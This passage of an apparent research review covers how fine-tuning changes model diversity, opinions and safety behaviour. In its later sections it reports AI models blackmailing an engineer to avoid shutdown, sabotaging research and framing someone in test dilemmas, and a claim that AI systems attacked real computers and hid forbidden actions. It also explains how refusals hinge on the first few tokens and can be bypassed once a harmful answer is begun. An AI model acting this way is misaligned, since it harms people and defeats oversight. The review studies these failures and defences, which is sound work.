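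OLMo 3's training data are public, so Hamilton and Mimno could look for the source. The 11 words were rare in the pre-training text. Among the stories in the post-training data, 3.0% of those used for SFT contained at least one of the words, compared with 8.0% for DPO and 10.9% for reinforcement learning. This makes the later stages a plausible cause, but the researchers did not test it by retraining a model without those stories. They also counted only the preferred answer in each DPO pair. If the words were just as common in the rejected answers, DPO would have done little to make the model favour them. The study included no base models, so it cannot show how often they write about Elias.

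In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) place the main narrowing earlier in training. They gave SFT, DPO and final checkpoints of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 (another open model family) 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each. After SFT, a model's answers to the same request already read like paraphrases of one another, and later stages made them only slightly more similar.

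To test whether SFT creates the shared ideas or brings out existing ones, the researchers fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 of LIMA's examples and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors concerned the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used images that a model might tend to use for them. The tuned model still used one image more than others for four of the topics. For example, it usually described time as a river.

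They then added one metaphor for each topic to the training data and counted how often its image appeared in 100 new answers:

- When the added image was already the model's favourite, it appeared in 48 to 92% of answers.
- When it had been the sixth most common, it appeared in 1 to 12%.
- When it was a food that the model had never used, as in "Time is a sandwich", the model did not adopt it. Time was still a river in 48% of answers.

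Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify shared ideas but not introduce them. Their results support only a weaker conclusion, because five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor in a training set of about a thousand examples were enough to make the model use it. The base model's existing preferences determine how easily it learns an idea, but do not prevent it from learning a new one.

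The typical content is narrow in both studies. The metaphor experiment suggests that the base model was already likely to produce much of it. This fits the selection view only if "format" includes ideas the model often repeats, such as the river metaphor.

### Several answers in one

A model whose answers vary less may still give each reader as much information. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argued that chat models put into one answer the information that base models spread over several. They compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 434 short questions about disputed topics, such as whether the gender pay gap is a myth, and on 50 open-ended questions from LIMA.

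On the disputed questions, the base model's answers averaged 37 words and the chat model's 412. GPT-4 sorted five answers per question into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". The base model mostly answered yes or no, while the chat model mostly presented both sides. The chat model was also more consistent from one answer to the next. Lake and colleagues describe this as a move from distributional pluralism, in which different answers express different views, to Overton pluralism, in which a single answer covers the range of reasonable views.

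They also checked whether the chat model had dropped useful information. For the 50 LIMA questions, GPT-4 rated how much of each base answer the chat answer covered and how helpful the base answer was. Base answers with material the chat model had left out were mostly unhelpful, so the researchers found little sign that tuning suppresses useful information. This finding depends on GPT-4's helpfulness ratings, and GPT-4 is itself a chat model.

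Fine-tuning may change the position a model takes even when the facts stay the same. When a user asks a yes-or-no question, the base model answers yes or no, while the chat model describes a range of opinions. That is probably better for an open question, but the set also included questions like whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark, where giving both sides equal weight would be worse than a plain no.

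More recent work supports the idea that variety between base answers overstates variety of meaning. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, sampled 100 answers to each of 100 prompts in each of four tasks, including story writing. They used base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. For stories, tuning cut the branching factor by 48 to 75%. But chat models often write longer stories, and each extra token adds a little uncertainty. The total entropy of a whole story, which adds up the uncertainty at every token, therefore changed much less consistently:

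| Model | Branching factor: base | Branching factor: chat | Total entropy: base | Total entropy: chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 4.03 | 2.11 | 445 | 454 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.24 | 3.07 | 1,320 | 471 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.68 | 2.16 | 692 | 892 |

Cheng and colleagues then tested how closely uncertainty per token was related to differences in meaning, measured by the distance between embeddings of whole answers. With length and task held constant, the relationship was almost three times as strong in the tuned models as in the base models (coefficients of 2.01 and 0.69 on a log-odds scale). Much of a base model's uncertainty apparently concerns wording, or leads to text that wanders without differing in meaning.

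The same analysis found that tuned models' answers were closer in meaning to one another than base models' answers were, when length and uncertainty per token were equal. Tuning therefore removes some variation in meaning as well as a good deal of variation in wording. Neither branching factor nor total entropy can distinguish between the two.

### Opinions during training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed models' stated opinions through training. They wrote 550 questions on 11 topics, based on prompts from people in 75 countries. One was "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" At each checkpoint the model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral towards the topic. They averaged these probabilities over a topic's questions to measure the model's stance on it.

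The researchers trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on one of two popular supervised fine-tuning datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, while Alpaca consists of synthetic instructions and answers. Training on WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and the rise was nearly complete after 9% of the training steps. Training the same model on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and that of a supportive answer by 0.15.

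Developers use WildChat and Alpaca to teach a model to follow instructions, not to teach it opinions. But 72.3% of the WildChat examples on related topics were neutral, and 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. A model that learns to answer from these examples also learns their positions.

Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference tuning with two standard datasets and report little further change. Most of their results support this, but those on climate change varied by method. One dataset raised support by only 0.01 with DPO, but by 0.20 with PPO (the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF) and by 0.27 with SimPO (a simplified relative of DPO). The SimPO increase is larger than Alpaca's effect on immigration.

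They attribute the generally small changes to the data, because the preferred and rejected answers in most pairs took similar positions and differed in length, tone or style. To test this, they created answers on opposite sides for 9,453 prompts. When the supportive answer was always preferred, DPO raised a Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53. When the opposing answer was preferred, the model moved only part of the way toward opposition. PPO barely changed the model's position either way, probably because it penalizes drift from the starting model.

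Preference tuning can therefore change opinions, but ordinary preference data mostly reward style because the answers being compared differ mainly in style. The view that alignment is superficial is accurate for this stage to the extent that developers use such data. It is less accurate for SFT, which LIMA described as teaching a format.

Is a neutral answer an opinion or a register? An assistant may list considerations on both sides because explanatory writing does so, much as an academic author hedges. *Whose Side Are You On?* found the same tendency in released models, which it tested on politicians' social media posts:

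| Family | Neutral answers: base | Neutral answers: chat |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.1% | 22.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 11.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5.1% | 16.2% |

*Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) suggests that developers may be aiming for political neutrality. Whatever their aim, a model that used to take a side and now declines to has changed both the wording and the content of its answer, as with hedges.

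### Uneven mixtures of opinion

Training data usually contain several opinions, and a tuned model does not always reproduce their proportions. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups disagreed, such as Democrats and Republicans. They then trained three base models on 11 mixtures, from 0% to 100% of answers matching one group. Their agreement score is

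A = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model gives each group's majority answer. Suppose a model sides with Democrats on 90 questions and with Republicans on 30. Its score is 0.75. If only 60% of the training answers were Democratic, training has amplified the imbalance by 0.15.

Liu and colleagues tried five sequences of SFT, DPO and GRPO, and all five amplified the imbalance on questions covered in training. The effect was weakest when training ended with GRPO. On questions outside the training data, opinions shifted in the same direction but by less, so the models had not just memorized answers. When the models reasoned before answering, their scores stayed close to the proportions in the data.

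Later training did not always undo an opinion. Liu and colleagues started from 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mixture brought all of them to about 0.5, but DPO on a balanced mixture left them close to where they had started. Reversing an extreme preference required a clear majority of answers from the other side.

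This is consistent with the finding in *Value Drifts* that SFT strongly influences opinions and that preference tuning tends to keep what SFT has established. DPO amplified opinions in Liu and colleagues' study but usually left them unchanged in *Value Drifts*. The data explain this difference, because Liu and colleagues always gave DPO pairs that differed in opinion. Both studies used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, and Liu and colleagues tested only multiple-choice answers, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to the largest chat models.

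### What a model can still write

Despite these changes in typical content, a base model may still be able to express everything its chat version can. Lake and colleagues tested this by trying to make base models reproduce the chat models' answers. To measure how similar two answers were, they reduced each to its set of distinct word stems, leaving out common words such as "the". They then divided the number of stems the answers shared by the number of distinct stems across both. For example, if one answer has the stems "solar", "wind" and "power" and the other has "wind", "power", "hydro" and "dam", they share two of five, so the similarity is 0.4.

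When the Llama 2 chat model answered the same question twice, the two answers had an average similarity of 0.34 on the LIMA questions and 0.36 on the disputed ones. With the best prompt, the closest of five base-model answers reached similarities of 0.33 and 0.31 to the chat model's answers. Lake and colleagues conclude that tuning captures useful behaviour of the base model without extending it.

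The comparison favours the base model because it sets the best of five attempts against an average, and because the best prompt included a summary of the answer the base model had to imitate. The experiment therefore shows that a base model can write the chat model's answer when given a summary of it, but not that it would have made the same points without one. Shared word stems are also a poor measure of opinion, since "the drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe" can have identical stems once common words are removed.

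*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) supports a similar conclusion by comparing how seven base models and their tuned versions represent moral language internally. The base models already had a structure that matched human moral labels, and tuning changed parts of it in ways that varied by model family. So a model can learn moral concepts in pre-training and still learn which position to take during tuning.

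Tuning may also make some content harder to obtain. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, distinguish a model's default opinion from its ability to express another on request. They used everyday dilemmas in which the two possible actions reflect opposite sides of a cultural difference, such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 models to favour one side, then tested them without guidance and with an instruction to answer from one side or the other.

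With SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions early in the first pass through the data. Their ability to follow instructions to take the opposite side declined more gradually, and it declined with DPO and RLHF too. Both effects extended to dilemmas about work and family, which the training data excluded.

The models may have refused to argue for the other side or failed to recognise it. To find out which, Dierking and colleagues described one side and asked the models which of the two actions matched it. In most cases where a model did not follow the instruction, it also failed this test. Further training on recognition questions alone restored much of the lost ability and left the default opinion mostly in place. This suggests the models had kept some of the relevant knowledge, though the extra training may also have retaught part of it.

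The researchers deliberately made the training one-sided and do not present it as a model of how companies train chat systems. Their results still show that a changed default and a lost ability are different effects, and that strong enough training can cause both. The difference also appeared in the models' own prose, where some checkpoints could still argue for the opposing action after they had stopped picking it from a list. Further training weakened that ability as well.

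## How far safety training reaches beyond the wording of refusals

A chat model that refuses to explain how to build a bomb may have learned only to open its reply with a stock phrase when it receives certain kinds of requests. Or it may have learned a general tendency to avoid causing harm, which would also show when nobody asks for anything forbidden, such as when it manages a company's email. In either case, the model would give the same refusal on an ordinary safety test.

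Researchers also mean different things when they call alignment shallow or deep. Some ask whether training changed the model's predictions throughout the answer or only in the first few tokens. Others ask which layers or internal representations changed. A third group asks how wide a range of situations the trained behaviour appears in. Training can be deep in one of these senses and shallow in another.

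### The first words of a refusal

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) examines how the effects of safety training vary with position in the response. The researchers gave 330 harmful instructions to the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, all now long out of date, and had GPT-4 judge whether each answer was harmful. Llama's chat model began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma's began with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

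The researchers then wrote the opening words of a refusal for the base models and let them continue. These are the shares of harmful answers:

| Opening supplied | Llama 2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Without these openings, the chat models gave harmful answers in 0% (Llama) and 2.1% (Gemma) of cases, so the base models with the longest opening were about as safe on this test as the chat models. The base models had evidently learned in pre-training that a text that starts with an apology and a refusal rarely goes on to give instructions.

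This is good evidence that the rest of a refusal needs little training, but the experiment made the most important choice, whether to refuse, for the base model. If an answer to a request for a pancake recipe began with "I apologize, but I cannot", the base model would probably refuse that too. A chat model has to decide which requests to refuse, and a test made up entirely of harmful requests cannot measure how well it does so.

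Qi and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the base and chat models at each token. They used harmful answers written by another model, whereas Lin and colleagues had used the chat model's own answers to ordinary requests. The divergence was much higher in the first few tokens than later. Safety training had therefore barely changed what the chat model would write after a harmful answer had begun. Qi and colleagues conclude that this kind of safety is fragile because it depends so heavily on the first few tokens.

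A model like this can still do well on a safety test, because a single unlikely token makes the whole answer unlikely. If training lowers the probability of a harmful answer's first token from 0.5 to 0.0005 and leaves the probabilities of all the later tokens unchanged, the whole answer becomes a thousand times less likely.

Nothing in standard training extends the change beyond the start of an answer. People who write example refusals for SFT refuse from the first word, since it would be odd to give half of a harmful answer and then decline. In RLHF, the reward model scores answers that the chat model writes. Once these nearly always start with a refusal, the later part of a harmful answer hardly ever appears in training, so it doesn't get corrected.

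### Training that changes later tokens

To correct this, Qi and colleagues wrote examples that human writers leave out, in which a harmful answer begins and then turns into a refusal. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training cases the refusal came immediately, and in the other half it came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, often in the middle of a sentence. They mixed these with ordinary requests and Llama's own earlier answers so that the model would stay useful.

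Meta had not published its training process, so the researchers could apply this method only as an extra stage on top of the finished chat model. The divergence from the base model rose in the later tokens of harmful answers, as intended. On one group of robustness tests, the share of harmful answers fell from between 42% and 57% to under 5%. The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

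Safety training now reached later positions in the response, but the model may still have learned a formula that it could use at any point instead of only at the start. Every safety example ended in a refusal, and the safety tests measured only whether the model complied with harmful requests.

Two projects from 2026 use the same kind of divergence profile to describe newer training methods. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models to examine the intention behind a request before answering. They then compared each token's probabilities with those of the same model before safety training. The divergence stayed high on safety data and low on general tasks. The researchers see this as a "deep and persistent change" in both the reasoning and the final answer.

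Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, had chat models write an assessment of the user's intention, then a decision to comply or refuse, and only then a reply. They compared three versions of a model:

- the original chat model
- the same model with a prompt that asks for the three-part format
- the prompted model after reinforcement learning

The second and third versions differ only in training. The divergence between them was spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded during the reply. Ma and colleagues interpret this as a success too. They think training has moved the safety-relevant change from a stock refusal into deliberation, and that the reply then largely follows from the decision.

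One group treats lasting divergence as a sign of depth, while the other accepts divergence that fades. The comparison by Ma and colleagues also contains a counterexample to the first view. A model that was prompted but given no extra training differed sharply from the original model at the first token and remained different throughout. Because the two had identical weights, a prompt asking for another layout was enough to produce the difference.

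Some of the divergence in *SAVeR²* could have a similar cause. Before reinforcement learning, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned their models on answers that assess the request, identify its intention, justify a refusal, refuse and offer a safe alternative. A model that has learned to write in this order will differ from its earlier version for as long as the pattern continues, whether or not it has become better at judging harm. Divergence is low on general tasks, so the change is selective. This counts against a uniform shift in style, but a format used only for suspicious requests would also be selective.

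The average itself needs some care. At position k, Sun and colleagues average over the answers that are at least k tokens long:

average KL at k = (1 / number of answers with at least k tokens) × sum of their divergences at k.

The right-hand end of such a curve is therefore based on only the longest answers. If long answers to harmful requests diverge more from the original model than short ones do, the curve can stay high even as divergence falls within each answer.

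The reverse inference is just as unreliable, because a model processes the whole request before it produces its first token. A change confined to that token could still depend on a careful assessment of what the user wants. A divergence profile shows where two models' text diverges, but not what causes the divergence.

### The assistant persona inside the network

Divergence profiles don't measure what happens inside the network. Chen, Perin and colleagues examined its hidden states, and their new output layer made Llama 2 base models as safe as the chat models on one test. Most of what a model needs to refuse was therefore probably already present in the base models' hidden states.

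*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's hidden states to measure how far it is acting as its usual assistant self. It covers the chat models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

1. They wrote prompts for 275 roles, among them consultant, bard and ghost, and had each model answer 240 questions in every role, with five different prompts per role.
2. Another model checked whether each answer really fitted the role.
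3. For each role, they averaged the hidden states over the tokens of the answers that passed. This gave one vector per role, or two if the model sometimes played the role fully and sometimes still called itself an AI.
4. They used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these vectors differ most.

In all three models, the most important direction ran from fantastical or bohemian characters at one end to roles such as evaluator, analyst and consultant at the other. The default assistant was almost at the end of the range, at a distance of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the next nine directions it was nearer the middle. The researchers therefore defined an "Assistant Axis" as

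axis = average hidden state as the default assistant − average of the role vectors.

Projecting an answer's hidden states onto this axis measures how assistant-like the model is at that moment. Lu and colleagues computed an axis at every layer and mostly used one from a middle layer. At every layer, the axis pointed in roughly the same direction as the main component of the role vectors, so the distinction between the assistant and other characters isn't confined to the last step before the model produces words.

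To find out whether alignment fine-tuning had created these directions, Lu and colleagues ran the chat model's answers in the various roles through Gemma's base model and repeated the analysis. They found nearly identical directions and think the base model probably acquired them in pre-training. In base models, the assistant end of the axis favours helpful human characters such as consultants and coaches.

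The comparison has the same weakness as the token counts, since the base model was given text that the chat model had written. A ghost's answers use different words from a consultant's, and any capable language model would represent that difference. The result shows that base and chat models represent characters similarly, but not that the base model would act like the assistant when generating its own text. The comparison also covers only one pair of models.

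Within those limits, the evidence fits the selection view. Fine-tuning seems to have moved the model to one end of a range that already existed, though Lu and colleagues write that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant persona. In conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the model's own nature, the hidden states tended to drift away from the assistant end, and this drift predicted harmful or bizarre answers. When the researchers kept the hidden states within their normal range along the axis, such answers became rarer and the models' capabilities did not suffer, which shows that position on the axis affects behaviour.

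When Lu and colleagues pushed the hidden states far from the assistant end, the register also changed, and the models often wrote in a mystical, theatrical style. Persona and wording are evidently connected inside the network, but only partly. On ordinary chat answers, the role directions accounted for 19% to 34% of the variation in hidden states. Lu and colleagues suppose that much of the rest concerns the answer's content and syntax.

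### Behaviour in situations unlike the training

If safety training gives a model a disposition, that disposition should show in situations where a stock refusal is no use. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested this on older Claude models from Anthropic. It followed up a 2025 result in which models from several companies behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI system that handled a company's email learned that an engineer was about to shut it down and was having an affair, and some models blackmailed him.

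Claude's safety training at that time consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the model had no tools. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that this training did not cover situations where the model had tools, so it relied on what it had learned in pre-training about AI systems in stories. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a test about sabotaging cancer research when the AI system in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so its good behaviour seems to have been tied partly to the Claude character.

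The researchers then trained Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and averaged its misbehaviour over three dilemmas, which offered it the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime:

| Additional training | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, with the right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with the right action and ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
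| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Each training example that closely matched the test showed the AI system resisting a similar temptation. Examples that showed only the right action made surprisingly little difference. Much better results came from examples written by a model that had been temporarily instructed to think about its values. Its answers therefore explained why it declined the unethical option.

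The last row is the most informative. In these examples the user has the dilemma and the model only gives advice, in an ordinary conversation without tools. They resemble the test much less than the near-copies do, yet 3 million tokens of them worked as well as 85 million tokens of near-copies. The model trained on advice also did best on a separate automated audit of many kinds of misbehaviour, whereas training on near-copies had not reduced misbehaviour on such audits. If the model had learned only a form of words, the improvement would be unlikely to carry over from advising a user to running an email account.

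The quality of the advice also mattered. Before training, Claude rewrote each answer to agree more closely with its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. Both versions were advice in the same format, so genre cannot explain the difference. The change in content is a probable explanation, although the rewriting must have changed the wording too.

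In another experiment, researchers taught a base model values by training it on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave admirably, rather than on conversations. They then trained it on a small amount of general chat data. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, though neither the documents nor the stories targeted blackmail. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning.

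However, the models had not fully adopted the character. They answered differently when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, a released model. This resembles the loose tether described in *The Assistant Axis*, although the two studies measured different things in different models.

Kutasov and colleagues used only a few scenarios and cannot fully explain why their methods work. They warn that a score of zero on these tests does not guarantee safety elsewhere. Lindsey (2026), writing for another team at Anthropic seven months later, is more pessimistic. He says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer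 systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

Lindsey's post limits the conclusions that the earlier results can support. Anthropic had been using the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Opus 4.5, and its researchers were still finding serious misbehaviour in kinds of work that the three dilemmas do not cover. The post doesn't refute the earlier results, because it explains a change in research priorities and is not an experiment.

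Training against a particular failure can have effects beyond the cases used in training. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents worked on one failure at a time and tried to improve several benchmarks at once, which may have kept their methods from overfitting to a single test. This is evidence that training against deception can reduce it in new cases, but leaves open whether the same training would also make a model less willing to sabotage research.

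These results show that some safety training teaches more than a formula for refusing, because it changes behaviour in tasks where that formula would not be used. But a model can also behave well on a test after training that changes little beyond what is tested, and the score alone is not enough to tell how far the training reaches.

### Why register analysis cannot measure depth by itself

Biber's method describes finished texts. Two chat models might both answer a harmful request with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that," even though only one has had the extra training that Qi and colleagues devised. Their refusals contain the same contractions, pronouns and verbs, so they get the same dimension scores. But if both models were given the beginning of a harmful answer, the one with the extra training would stop partway through, while the other would carry on.

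Researchers cannot tell from a model's text where in the network fine-tuning made changes, because a base model with a new output layer could produce the same sentence as a chat model with weights retrained throughout. To tell the two apart, they have to intervene in the network, as Chen, Perin and colleagues did, or read its hidden states, as Lu and colleagues did.

Even with text from many situations, researchers would still have to check what the model did in each one to learn how far safety training reaches. *Teaching Claude Why* reproduces some of a model's reasoning about the blackmail dilemma before and after training on advice. Before training, the model calls blackmail an ethical grey area and decides to use the affair as leverage. Afterwards, it goes through five options and accepts the shutdown. The second passage is longer and more orderly, but both are first-person deliberation,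 largely in the present tense, with many uses of "would" and "could". Counts of pronouns, tenses and modal verbs would therefore be fairly similar for the two passages, even though a reader can easily see that the decisions are opposite.

The wording of the training data is an equally poor guide to the values a model learns. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values after pre-training and before alignment fine-tuning. Two models fine-tuned on the same example answers, written in the same register, could still end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on earlier.

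Register counts become useful here when researchers combine them with another measurement. For example, the theatrical prose reported in *The Assistant Axis* suggests that a change of register might be an early sign that a model is drifting out of its assistant role. Researchers could test this by counting Biber features turn by turn in long conversations while recording the hidden states and any harmful answers. If the register regularly shifted before the behaviour did, it would be a warning sign that is easy to measure, even for models whose weights are not public.
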